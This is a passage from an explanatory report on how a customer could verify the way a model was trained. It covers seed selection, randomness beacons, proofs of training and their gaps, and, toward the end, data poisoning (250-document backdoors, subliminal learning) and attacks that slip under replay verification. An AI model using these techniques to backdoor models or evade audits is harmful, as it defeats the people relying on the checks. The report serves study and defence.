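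The generator's published design could also be at fault. Someone could write a generator that derives a secret direction from the seed and then places all the weights in thin slices along that direction. Without the seed, no one could tell the output from properly generated samples of a normal distribution, so the generator would meet the usual cryptographic standard. Yet every network layer it produced would contain a backdoor, and anyone with the seed could compute the key. A customer who checked only whether the output looked random would miss the backdoor and accept the generator.

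The best protection is to use a generator that other people designed for other purposes and that cryptographers have studied for years, such as one built on SHA-256. Snoogle then has no opportunity to design a trap into it. The step that turns bits into normally distributed numbers also needs to be a well-studied design from someone else, because a customised version could hide the same trap.

### What a search through seeds can achieve

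Snoogle could instead use an honest generator and search for a seed that happens to give it a backdoor. Suppose it wants a particular vector to serve as a hidden-collision key, which means that the first layer must map the vector almost to zero. If the layer has m rows, it produces m outputs for this vector. Measured in standard deviations, these are m independent standard normal numbers. The probability that all of them lie within κ of zero is

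(2Φ(κ) − 1)^m,

where Φ(κ) is the share of the bell curve to the left of κ. A search through N seeds can be expected to succeed about once when this probability is 1/N. The table gives the result for 2⁶⁰ seeds, or about 10¹⁸.

| Rows in the layer (m) | Typical largest output with one honest seed | Largest output with the best of 2⁶⁰ seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 0.32 |
| 256 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
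| 1,000 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

With 10 rows, the search brings every output close to zero. With 256 rows, as in the clothing model, it only halves the largest output, which is still too large for a collision. The search budget is also generous, since a thousand of the graphics cards that Bernstein and colleagues used for their curve search would need about 11 weeks to compute 2⁶⁰ hashes, and testing a seed takes more work than computing one hash.

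Snoogle gains nothing by testing many vectors on each seed. Every test of one vector on one seed has the same chance of success, so if Snoogle tries a thousand vectors per seed, the same number of tests covers only a thousandth as many seeds.

More effective searches exist, but anyone can use them. For a vector of 100 entries that are all +1 or −1, one standard deviation is 10, so the search with 10 rows reaches outputs of about 0.2. The programs that Bogdanov and colleagues ran on a layer of that size reached 0.03 without choosing the seed. Snoogle could run those programs on many seeds and keep the best layer, but anyone could then run them on the same layer. Neither search would come close to the planted keys in that experiment.

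Finding a seed that produces the Fourier backdoor is even less feasible. The 2026 implementation uses 1,200 features, and each has a one-in-five chance of landing within 0.1 of a half-integer. All 1,200 would do so for about one seed in 10⁸³⁹. There are only about 10⁷⁷ 256-bit seeds, so almost certainly none of them works.

A backdoor therefore requires hundreds of coincidences at once, too many to find by searching through seeds. An ordinary preference, such as that of the one-in-a-thousand model that favours Snoogle's sister company, requires only one, and recomputing the layer would not reveal that Snoogle had searched for it. Using a conventional seed such as 42 reduces this risk, as a nothing-up-my-sleeve number does, because it leaves Snoogle few seeds to choose from. If there are 20 seeds that nobody would question, the chance that at least one of them gives the favoured model is about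 2 per cent. To remove even that chance, Snoogle must have no influence over the seed.

### Flipping a coin at a distance

Manuel Blum showed in the early 1980s how two people who distrust each other can flip a coin by telephone. The same method can produce a seed. Suppose the bank and Snoogle want a random number from 0 to 15. Snoogle picks 11 and sends the bank a commitment to it. The bank replies with its own number, 7. Snoogle then opens the commitment, and both parties add the two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 16. The sum is 18, so the result is 2.

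The bank couldn't control the result because it didn't know Snoogle's number when it picked 7, and neither could Snoogle, because it had already committed to 11. If at least one of them picked at random, the result is random. Without the commitment, whoever revealed their number second could get any result they liked. For a real seed, both sides would use 256-bit numbers.

Snoogle has one advantage, because it learns the result as soon as the bank says 7, before opening its own commitment. If it dislikes the result, it can claim that its computer has crashed. Choi (2025) points out in *Distributed Randomness in Adversarial Settings* that Blum's protocol does not deal with this, and that nobody can tell a deliberate withdrawal from an honest failure. If the two start again, Snoogle gets another draw. If the bank carries on alone and uses its own 7, Snoogle has in effect chosen between 2 and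 7.

Extra rounds of messages reduce this advantage but can't eliminate it. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that in any coin-flipping protocol with r rounds, a cheat who controls at least half of the participants can bias the result by an amount proportional to 1/r. When there are only two participants, each is half of the total, so either one can cheat this way. The bank could require a deposit that Snoogle loses if it withdraws, but this works only if the deposit is worth more to Snoogle than a better seed.

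### The last to reveal

The problem grows when several participants work together. Suppose that many people have committed to numbers and all but two have opened them, and that the total so far leaves 7. The last two are partners who committed to 11 and 6. If the rules ignore anyone who fails to open, the partners can choose among four results:

- 7 if neither opens
- 2 if only the first opens
- 13 if only the second opens
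- 8 if both open

If the last k participants are partners, each can open or stay silent, so together they can choose from up to 2ᵏ results. Ten partners would have 1,024 seeds to choose from and a 64 per cent chance of finding one that Snoogle's sister company would like.

Ethereum, a blockchain with about $80 billion of staked currency, has this flaw. It divides time into epochs of 32 slots, each lasting 12 seconds, and picks one participant per slot to propose a block of transactions. Each proposer signs the number of the epoch, and the software mixes a hash of the signature into a running random value called the RANDAO. Only one valid signature exists for each proposer and epoch, so a proposer can't try different ones, but they can skip their turn. The final value determines who proposes blocks in a later epoch, so someone who controls the last two slots can compute the four values that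 result from proposing or skipping in each, and pick the one that gives them the most slots.

The damage so far is small. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) calculates that a participant with 5 per cent of the stake could propose at most 5.048 per cent of the blocks, and one with 20 per cent at most 20.68 per cent. Participants rarely control a long run of slots at the end of an epoch. Even one with 20 per cent of the stake controls both of the last two slots only 4 per cent of the time. A participant who skips a turn also loses the reward for that block.

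These figures assume that the manipulator cares only about the number of blocks. In *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) found that manipulation pays better when the next proposer can collect part of a skipped block's reward, or when consecutive blocks are worth more together than separately. They also found that large enough penalties for skipping the last slots would make honesty the best strategy. If an AI developer took its seed from the RANDAO, that would add an incentive from outside the blockchain to manipulate it, which none of these calculations include.

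The developer would not even need to own any stake. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a program that lets whoever controls the last k slots auction the choice among the 2ᵏ possible values. With three slots, the developer could bid for a choice of eight seeds. If only one seed in a thousand suits the developer, the chance that any of the eight does is less than 1 per cent, but it rises if the developer can also choose the day of the draw.

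### Public beacons

Michael Rabin proposed in 1983 that a trusted service broadcast fresh random values at regular intervals. Such a service is now called a randomness beacon. If Snoogle announces on Monday that it will use the value a beacon publishes at noon on Tuesday, neither Snoogle nor the bank takes part in generating the value, and anyone can look it up later.

NIST operates a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, each value combines the output of at least two generators, one of which measures single photons. NIST numbers, time-stamps and signs each value and includes a hash of the previous one, so it can't change an old value without breaking the chain. NIST suggests using the beacon to assign court cases to judges or to pick officials for financial audits. The service is still a beta version, and *A Reference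 for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), which specifies it, was still a draft in January 2025. NIST warns users not to take secret keys from the beacon, because its values are public.

The hash chain protects values already published, but it doesn't stop NIST from choosing the next one. NIST could generate a thousand values privately and publish the one it liked best, and nobody could tell from the chain. Because NIST also published Dual EC, some people may want more than its word that it doesn't do this. Quantum measurements don't solve the problem, because NIST itself describes the assurance from its quantum experiments as internal, meaning that it convinces only the people who run the equipment.

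The randomness beacon drand spreads trust over many operators. League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* reports that over twenty independent organisations run it, including universities and the internet company Cloudflare. Each holds a share of a signing key. In every round, the members sign the round number with their shares, and any sufficiently large group of these partial signatures combines into one complete signature. The random value is a hash of that signature. According to drand's *quicknet is live* (2023), its newest network produces a value every three seconds.

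This design removes the last revealer's choice. A given key and round number have only one valid signature, which is the same whichever members contribute. A member who stays silent doesn't change the value, but if too many stay silent, the group can't produce one.

A large enough group of dishonest members could still compute values in advance. They couldn't change the values, but they could tell Snoogle what Tuesday's seed would be, and Snoogle could then adjust its training program to suit it. Such a leak would leave no trace in the published values. Choi argues that the assumption of an honest majority has failed in practice, and cites the 2022 theft of $625 million from the Ronin network, which belonged to the online game Axie Infinity.

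A cautious user can hash the values of two beacons together, so that a cheat would have to corrupt both. The order of publication matters here too, because if NIST published its value a few seconds after drand, it could choose one that gave the combination it wanted. The NIST design therefore has each beacon commit to its next random contribution in advance, just as Snoogle committed to 11.

### Delay functions

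Another way to defeat the last revealer is to keep the result unknown until it is too late to react. Everyone publishes their number by a deadline, without committing to it first. A slow calculation, called a delay function, then turns the collected numbers into the result. If the calculation takes an hour and the last participant sees the other numbers only ten minutes before the deadline, they can't tell which number would help them. Cleve's bound does not apply here, because his proof assumes that a cheat can work out the result in time.

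The calculation must be hard to split among many machines. Repeated squaring works because each step needs the previous result. For example, starting from 3, squaring repeatedly and keeping the remainder after each division by 77 gives 9, 4, 16, 25 and so on. With a divisor of several hundred digits, nobody knows how to skip steps without extra information. Some versions come with a short proof that lets others check the result much faster than they could compute it.

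The extra information is a trapdoor. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can work out in a few steps that a million squarings end at 25. The same shortcut works for anyone who knows the factors of a huge divisor. A delay function of this type therefore depends on a fixed value that somebody could have planted, so a user has to ask where the divisor came from. Choi notes that mathematical structures called class groups can remove the need for a trusted party to generate it.

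The delay must also be long enough for the fastest hardware a cheat might own, and since nobody knows exactly how fast that is, honest users have to wait longer. Bicorn, one of Choi's own protocols, avoids the wait in most cases. Participants commit and reveal as in Blum's method, and if they all reveal their numbers, the result is available immediately. If someone refuses, the others can recover the missing number with a slow calculation, so refusing doesn't change the result.

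### Ceremonies for values with a secret behind them

Some public values can't come straight from a beacon because they must have a particular mathematical structure, and whoever generates them learns a secret. Several kinds of zero-knowledge proof need such public parameters, and anyone who knows the secret behind them can forge proofs. A ceremony reduces this risk by dividing the secret among many people.

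Suppose the ceremony uses remainders after division by 23, as in the earlier example, and starts from 5. The first participant secretly picks 3 and raises 5 to the third power, which leaves a remainder of 10. The second secretly picks 4 and raises 10 to the fourth power, which leaves 18. The final value is the remainder of 5¹², but each participant knows only one factor of the exponent. If the numbers are too large for anyone to find the exponent by trial, the secret exponent is lost as soon as one participant destroys their factor.

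Each participant must prove that they built on the previous value. Otherwise the last one could discard everybody else's work and publish a power of 5 whose exponent they know. With this proof, the ceremony prevents a planted value, but the last participant can still try many exponents and keep the result they like best. The organisers can remove this freedom by using a later beacon value as the final exponent.

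The members of drand held a ceremony to create their shared signing key. QRL, which took part, describes in *Celebrating Six Years of Post-Quantum Security* how each node made a key pair and put the public key in a common file. The nodes then ran a protocol that created the shared key. Outsiders have to trust that enough members kept their shares of the key secret, because no later check can show that they did.

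### Fixing every rule before the draw

In 2016 Thomas Baignères and colleagues at the French company CryptoExperts applied these ideas to an elliptic curve. Brainpool's designers could have defended about a million different derivations. To avoid that problem, Baignères and his colleagues published every rule first and then took the seed from a later public event.

CryptoExperts' *Million Dollar Curve* documents how a team generated a curve from lottery results. On 27 January the team committed to the security requirements and to a program that turns any seed into a curve. Two days later it committed to a list of 260 lottery draws around the world and to the program that would convert their results into a seed. The draws took place between 1 and 14 February. On 15 February anyone could run the two programs, which rejected every candidate curve before the 29,535th.

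The team published the hashes of its files in many places, including Twitter, a digital notary and an audio recording on SoundCloud, so that nobody would have to trust a single timestamp. The extra copies proved useful when a photo-sharing site later suspended the account that held one of them. The rules also covered draws that did not take place. Five of the 260 draws didn't happen as listed, four of them probably because of the Brazilian carnival, and the program ignored them. Without that rule, the team would have had to decide how to handle them after seeing the other results, and could have chosen whichever option it preferred.

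CryptoExperts had earlier published a practice curve, made in the same way but with invented dates. The team warned people not to use it, because they had written the rules in December 2015 for draws that had taken place in October. Its files look just like those for the real curve. Only the dated commitments show whether the team could have adapted the procedure to the results.

The lotteries drew the sharpest criticism. In a mailing-list post titled *Million Dollar Curve*, Bernstein (2016) recalled that an insider had installed hidden software on the computer that drew the numbers for Hot Lotto, an American lottery on CryptoExperts' list, and won $14.3 million. Someone who secretly controlled the last draws could try different results and choose the curve, with far more freedom than a designer who has to defend the fastest curve.

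CryptoExperts replies that a cheat would have to rig all of the last draws, in several countries. But rigging only the final draw would still give the cheat many values to choose from. A lottery that picks 6 numbers out of 49 has almost 14 million possible results, about 14 times the number of derivations open to Brainpool's designers. A delay function would help, because the cheat would not know which result to choose.

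In *The importance of rigidity in cryptographic standards*, Baignères (2016) compared the lotteries with Unicorn, a system that does use a delay. Unicorn collects tweets with a certain hashtag until a deadline, adds a webcam picture of a car park and feeds everything into a slow hash function. Anyone who doubts the result can contribute a tweet. But people can delete tweets, and the organiser has to act during the process and so could interrupt it, whereas nobody can stop a dozen national lotteries. Baignères found both systems convincing but accepted that others did not, and concluded that no source of public randomness would ever be perfect.

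### A checklist for one seed

The procedure is much simpler for an AI model than for a curve. Snoogle announces that the seed will be the hash of its commitment together with the drand value for a stated future round. It commits to the training program and data, waits for that round, computes the seed and starts training.

| Item | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The rule is published, including what happens if the random value is missing | Reinterpreting the random value after seeing it |
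| The generator is named, with its version, rounding and conversion to normal numbers | A planted layer or a purpose-built generator |
| The commitment to the program and data has a date from several independent sources | Backdating, as with the practice curve |
| The randomness comes from after the commitment | Choosing the seed to suit the program, or the program to suit the seed |
| A public log records every retry | Repeating the procedure and showing only the best result |

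The provision for missing values matters because even good beacons occasionally fail, and without it Snoogle could choose the replacement. Quantum Computing Report says that CURBy, a quantum beacon at the University of Colorado, produced a value in 99.7 per cent of attempts during its first 40 days.

Retries are the hardest item to police. Snoogle could register 5,000 models, each with its own commitment and its own future round, and release only the one it liked. It could also train a model properly, dislike the result and cancel the release, like the participant who refuses to reveal. Banning retries would be unreasonable, because developers also cancel models for good reasons. But a complete log lets outsiders work out how much the retries could have helped. If it shows 20 runs, Snoogle had about a 2 per cent chance of finding a one-in-a-thousand preference. The log would miss any runs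 that Snoogle registered under another company's name.

No AI developer appears to have published a record that meets all five conditions for a deployed model. Developers who release their training code with its seed meet at most the first two, and they usually pick the seed themselves. The closest is a research proposal by Zhao and colleagues, in which the trainer has to use designated seeds and a verifier repeats randomly chosen training stages.

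## Learned weights: what a proof of training can and cannot show

Public randomness can show where Snoogle's seed came from, but the bank also needs to know where the finished model came from. Anyone can derive a frozen layer from its seed in seconds, but deriving learned weights means repeating the whole training run with the same starting weights, the same examples in the same order, and the same training program and settings. That takes as much computing power as the original training, and a bank with that much would not have needed Snoogle to train the model.

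Almost nobody could afford to train the largest models a second time. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites estimates of $60 million to $120 million for training a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024 with 405 billion weights. Researchers are therefore looking for a cheaper proof of training, meaning evidence that given weights came from running a stated procedure on stated data.

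### The same seed on different hardware

Someone who did repeat the run would often get different weights anyway. Computers round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics card splits long sums among thousands of threads, and different types of card split them differently. The resulting differences in the totals begin in the last digits and grow, because every training step builds on the one before.

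In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained an image classifier with 23 million weights on three types of graphics card, using the same software and the same seed. The three models were right 89.9, 90.2 and 90.7 per cent of the time. Repeated runs on one type of card gave identical results, so the hardware caused the difference. If the bank's auditor reruns the training and gets different weights, a dishonest Snoogle can therefore blame the auditor's graphics card.

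To prevent this, Srivastava and her colleagues have both sides compute with 64-bit numbers and round each intermediate result to 32 bits. The rounding usually removes the small differences between cards. Occasionally, the two results still fall on either side of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 do when rounded to whole numbers. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in doubtful cases, and the auditor copies those decisions.

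With the log, the auditor reproduced the trainer's weights exactly for every pairing of the three cards, both for the image classifier and for further training of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The main drawback is the size of the log, which for the image classifier is about 91 megabytes per step even after compression, or about 7 terabytes for a run of 78,000 steps.

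Exact reproducibility also makes disputes easy to settle. Both sides save a hash of the weights after each step. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from the halfway point, then repeat this within whichever half contains the first mismatch. For 78,000 steps, 17 comparisons are enough to find it. A judge then has to rerun only that step, although an auditor must already have repeated the whole run.

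The log also gives the trainer some choice over the final model. Where a result lies close to a rounding boundary, Snoogle can record whichever direction it prefers, and n such cases allow up to 2ⁿ different models. The better reason to consider this danger small is that Snoogle can't tell what a rounding decision will lead to without continuing the training, so it can select among a few models but can't insert a backdoor of its choosing. Srivastava and colleagues argue instead that corrections are rare, but 20 corrections a step add up to more than 1.5 million over the whole run. They also found that coarser rounding made corrections unnecessary in their tests, with little effect on the models' performance. An auditor who required coarser rounding could do without the log, which would remove the trainer's choice.

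The trainer supplies the random numbers in this scheme, so the bank would also have to add a rule for drawing the seed.

### Replaying parts of a run

Hengrui Jia and colleagues had proposed a check that needs less computation in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which examples went into each batch. A verifier then picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one save to the next and compares the results. The scheme relies on training being hard to run backwards, so that someone who has stolen a finished model should find it hard to invent a series of steps that leads to it.

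The trainer draws the starting weights from a stated distribution. If the verifier only tests whether they look like draws from that distribution, a first layer of "Gaussian pancakes" will pass, so this scheme also needs a seed and a named generator.

Because hardware differs, the verifier has to accept an approximate match. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that different batches can produce nearly the same update, so a trainer can present a record that leaves out some of the data it used and still pass the replay.

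Small deviations can also add up. Rounding errors in honest training mostly point in unrelated directions, so after 10,000 steps their total is typically about 100 times the size of a single error. An attacker who deviates by the same amount in one chosen direction at every step moves the weights by 10,000 times the size of a single error. The verifier misses this because each replay starts from the attacker's own saved weights.

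In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an attack of this kind. It pushed each update in a direction that changed the model's answers to chosen inputs, while staying within the verifier's tolerance. Overall test scores hardly changed. The attack succeeded against proof-of-learning even when the trainer saved the weights after every step.

Their own system, OVIG, compares gradients instead of weights. It looks at the whole range of differences rather than one total distance, because a total can hide a large change to a few weights. Honest runs on various graphics cards determine how much difference to allow. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the randomness in advance, which leaves the trainer less freedom than in the other replay schemes. After the trainer has committed to its record, a committee replays randomly chosen stretches of the training run.

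None of the attacks the researchers tried got past OVIG, even when the trainer saved its weights only once in 2,000 steps. The system added a computing overhead of 14.3 per cent and rejected at most 1.1 per cent of honest stretches of training. But its allowance comes from measurement, not from a proof that nothing harmful fits inside it. Proof-of-learning also looked sound until somebody designed an attack to exploit its allowance. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimiser's state, the running averages that many training programs use to calculate each update.

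### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof needs no tolerance and no auditor to repeat the run, and it lets the trainer keep the data and weights private. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves each training step and folds the proofs into one. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes and a verifier can check it in 130 milliseconds, however long the run was.

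The proof takes a long time to produce. For an image classifier with 10 million weights and batches of 16 pictures, Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove each training step. One pass through the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 has 3,125 steps, so proving it would take about a month, and training normally requires many passes. The proof covers only the updates to the weights, so the bank would still have to establish separately how the starting weights were produced.

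The proof takes so much computation partly because it has to account for every intermediate value, not only the final weights, and partly because of the arithmetic. These proofs use whole numbers and exact remainders, while graphics cards are built for fast, approximate fractions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that existing systems therefore prove a different calculation from the one the hardware performed. The bank can avoid this mismatch by deploying exactly the whole-number version that the proof covers, if that version is accurate enough.

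Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, takes less computation to prove. LoRA, a popular method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that a system called VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one LoRA training step for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 29 days.

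*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that begins from a public model and a committed dataset and covers how the program picked each batch. The paper reports times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step and concludes that complete proofs of fine-tuning are feasible today. Xia and colleagues list the size of the paper's model as not reported, which makes the times hard to compare.

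A public starting model prevents Snoogle from substituting one of its own, but somebody may have hidden a backdoor in the public model before its release. Snoogle could then fine-tune that model honestly, prove every step and still deliver a model in which the backdoor works.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is much faster because it leaves the training out of the proof. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks some texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion.

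zkLLMPoT is an audit, like those of accuracy and fairness described earlier. Despite its name, it is not a proof of training in this report's sense, because it proves nothing about the data, the seed or the starting weights. Like the bank's own accuracy test, it would almost certainly miss a backdoor.

### Random checks during training

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to get most of the assurance with a small fraction of the computation. Their program runs alongside the training and keeps a signed record of every step. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of directions to produce a much smaller table of numbers, called a sketch, and stores a hash of the sketch. The sketch is quick enough to compute at every step.

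The sketch prevents the trainer from swapping the weights between steps, because each step must start from the sketch that the previous step ended with. Liu and Sharma proved that a change to the weights that leaves the sketch the same must alter many of them at once, so comparing a few randomly chosen weights is likely to expose it.

The program replays 1 per cent of the training steps to check that they followed the stated rule. It chooses them only after the trainer has recorded the result. The verifier holds the complete starting state, including the initial weights, so the trainer can't change it later. On a language model with 2.02 billion weights, training with the whole system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

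If k steps are false, the replays miss all of them with probability 0.99ᵏ. They catch a trainer who cheats in 100 steps 63 per cent of the time, and one who cheats in 1,000 steps almost always. When Liu and Sharma ran tests with altered training data, they spread the tampering evenly over the run, and the results closely matched the theory.

A trainer could instead concentrate the tampering in one step, which would escape replay 99 times in 100. Currently, only a replay shows whether a step followed the rule, so a single false step could in principle replace the entire model with one that Snoogle prepared elsewhere. Because the protocol treats an abandoned run as a failure, Snoogle cannot keep trying until no replay hits the false step, but at these odds it would rarely need a second attempt. Replaying every step that moves the weights unusually far would make this attack harder.

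The other weak point is the program that signs the record, because it runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, copy its code or modify it unnoticed. They protect it with white-box cryptography, which is meant to hide secret keys inside software that an attacker controls completely. The technique has a poor history, and cryptographers broke its pioneering design within two years of its publication in 2002. A trainer who extracted the keys could sign a record of a run that never took place.

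Liu and Sharma also describe a version that replaces this protection with a zero-knowledge proof, but they chose the hidden keys for speed. Special hardware is another option, but it has a similar weakness. Srivastava and colleagues point out that customers lose all assurance if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one graphics card.

For the largest models, proof of training is so far only a design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the trainer publish commitments to its data, starting weights and training procedure, including the seed. During training, the trainer would also publish hashes of intermediate results while the auditor's own device recorded the traffic between machines. That independent record would make it hard to invent a run. The auditor could then pick a step and demand a zero-knowledge proof for randomly chosen numbers in it.

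They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly to make the graphics cards give repeatable results, and that a working version is about 36 months away. They list thirteen unsolved problems, the riskiest of which is proving the backward calculation that produces the gradient, in the arithmetic that graphics cards actually use, for a model with at least a million weights.

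Sampling limits this design as well. Checking 4,605 random entries of a table will almost certainly reveal a deviation that affects 1 per cent of the table's entries. If the deviation affects only one entry in a million, the same check has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of finding it. Nobody has shown that a backdoor must alter more than one entry in a million.

| Procedure | What it checks | Who supplies the seed and starting weights |
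|---|---|---|
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | The whole run, exactly | The trainer supplies the random numbers |
| *Proof-of-Learning* | Chosen stretches, approximately | The trainer, from a stated distribution |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | Random stretches, approximately | The customer |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | Every step | The parties have to agree separately |
| Verifiable fine-tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Every step of the fine-tuning | A public starting model, with provable choice of batches |
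| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | The finished model's score | Outside the proof |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | A random 1 per cent of steps | The verifier holds the starting state |
| Design for the largest models (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Random parts of chosen steps | The trainer commits to them beforehand |

Snoogle could still have selected the seed even if a verifier holds the starting state or a commitment to it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's 2023 work on proving which data a model learned from includes a way to fix the seed verifiably in advance. Any of the procedures that cover the training itself could use this method or take the seed from a public beacon.

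### What a complete proof would establish

A future proof might have none of these gaps. It would show that

θ = Train(D, r, s),

where θ stands for the finished weights, D for the committed data, r for the recipe (the program and all its settings) and s for a seed from public randomness. It would also show that the starting weights came from that seed.

A complete proof of training would stop Snoogle from editing the weights after training, drawing the first layer's weights around a secret direction, or delivering a different model from the one it trained. If the bank also read the program and found nothing suspicious, Snoogle could not have added a signature check either. The undetectability theorems assume that the attacker controls the training process, and a complete proof would take that control away.

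But the equation also holds if the model learns a backdoor from the data. A training program that nobody has tampered with still learns whatever patterns the examples contain, whether or not somebody put them there on purpose. The proof would then correctly certify that the backdoor came from the stated data.

### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

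They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, using more text for the larger models in proportion to their size. Some of the documents contained a short trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make a model of any size produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

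This experiment shows that a dataset's size offers little protection by itself. But the backdoor was crude and only made the model write gibberish, which is a nuisance. Teaching a model something subtler, such as approving certain loans, might take more than 250 documents.

Inspecting the data at random would probably not help either. If the average document has 1,000 words or word fragments, the largest model in the study was trained on about 260 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250.

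A proof of training helps against a trainer who secretly adds such documents. If Snoogle put one undeclared document into each of 250 steps, Training Witnesses would detect this with a probability of about 92 per cent. But if Snoogle listed the documents in its declared dataset, every step would run as declared and every replay would succeed. Someone other than Snoogle could also plant the documents, because developers collect much of their text from the web, where anyone can publish 250 pages.

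### Data that look harmless

A reader could have found something strange in the documents in that study. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data in which a reader would find nothing strange. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write thousands of lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain list, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and about 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

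The same thing happened when the lists came from a model that earlier training had made malicious. The copy gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of a set of harmless questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists. Copies trained on an ordinary model's lists almost never did this.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different weights. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher in general, whatever the outputs are about.

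The starting weights therefore create a risk that the proofs don't address. A public starting model lets everyone check the fine-tuning, but it also lets an attacker tailor data to that model. When Snoogle trains a model from scratch, the bank can prevent this by drawing the seed only after Snoogle has committed to the data, so that nobody can tailor the data to the starting weights. This doesn't work for fine-tuning, because the starting model exists before anyone collects the data.

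### Proofs about the data

The obvious next step is to demand proofs about the data too. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) divide a model's life into stages and look for ways to verify each one. For training, there are the proofs described above. Raw data can carry digital signatures, for example from the camera that took a picture. Between these two stages, developers select, clean and convert the data, and they found that current practice can't fully verify this step. Even cropping a picture invalidates the camera's signature. Balan, Learney and Wood knew of no system that connects verified stages from the raw data to the model's answers.

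A signature would show where a document came from, not whether it is harmless. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a trainer could apply a public filter to a random sample of its data to prove how much of the data the filter would flag. That could support a claim that less than 1 per cent of a dataset is pornographic, but the sample would almost certainly miss 250 harmful documents among 260 million. A list of numbers would also pass any filter for offensive content.

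Liu and Sharma offer a more precise tool, a record containing fingerprints of short passages, which lets a verifier check whether a particular text was part of the training. If researchers discovered a set of poisoned documents, customers could find out which models had been trained on exact copies. The check would miss rewritten versions, and it works only after somebody has discovered the documents.

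The main appeal of a zero-knowledge proof is that Snoogle doesn't have to show anyone its data, but this secrecy makes poisoning harder to detect because the evidence would be in the data. An auditor who could read the data would have a better chance of finding poisoning than one who had only the weights, because at least the crude kind leaves visible documents behind. The bank may therefore have to choose between a proof that protects Snoogle's data and an inspection that could find something in them. Without the inspection, it has to rely on examining the finished weights.

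### Twenty open choices

A dishonest developer can also leave the data clean and select the training recipe. Before training a loan classifier, someone must decide whether to include applications from before a change in the law, whether to remove duplicates, how to fill in missing incomes, how fast the weights should change and when to stop. Twenty such decisions with two defensible answers each give 2²⁰ recipes, just over a million. Bernstein and colleagues counted about as many ways to derive a curve like Brainpool's.

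If the resulting models behaved like independent draws, Snoogle would be practically certain to find the one-in-a-thousand model that favours its sister company. Recipes that differ in a single setting often give similar models, so the number of independent draws is probably smaller. But Snoogle can also guide its search by keeping the settings that bring it closer to what it wants and varying the rest.

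Computing power limits this search far more than the search for a curve, where testing a candidate takes a fraction of a second. Nobody can train a million versions of a large language model. But a loan classifier might train in ten seconds, and a hundred machines could then try all the recipes in little more than a day. Snoogle would prove only the last run, and that proof would be valid.

As with a threshold or a seed, the remedy is to commit to the recipe before anyone can see what it produces. This is harder for a recipe because honest developers also find good settings by trying many of them. By the time Snoogle is ready to commit, it has legitimately seen the results of hundreds of trial runs, and the bank can't tell whether Snoogle looked only at accuracy.

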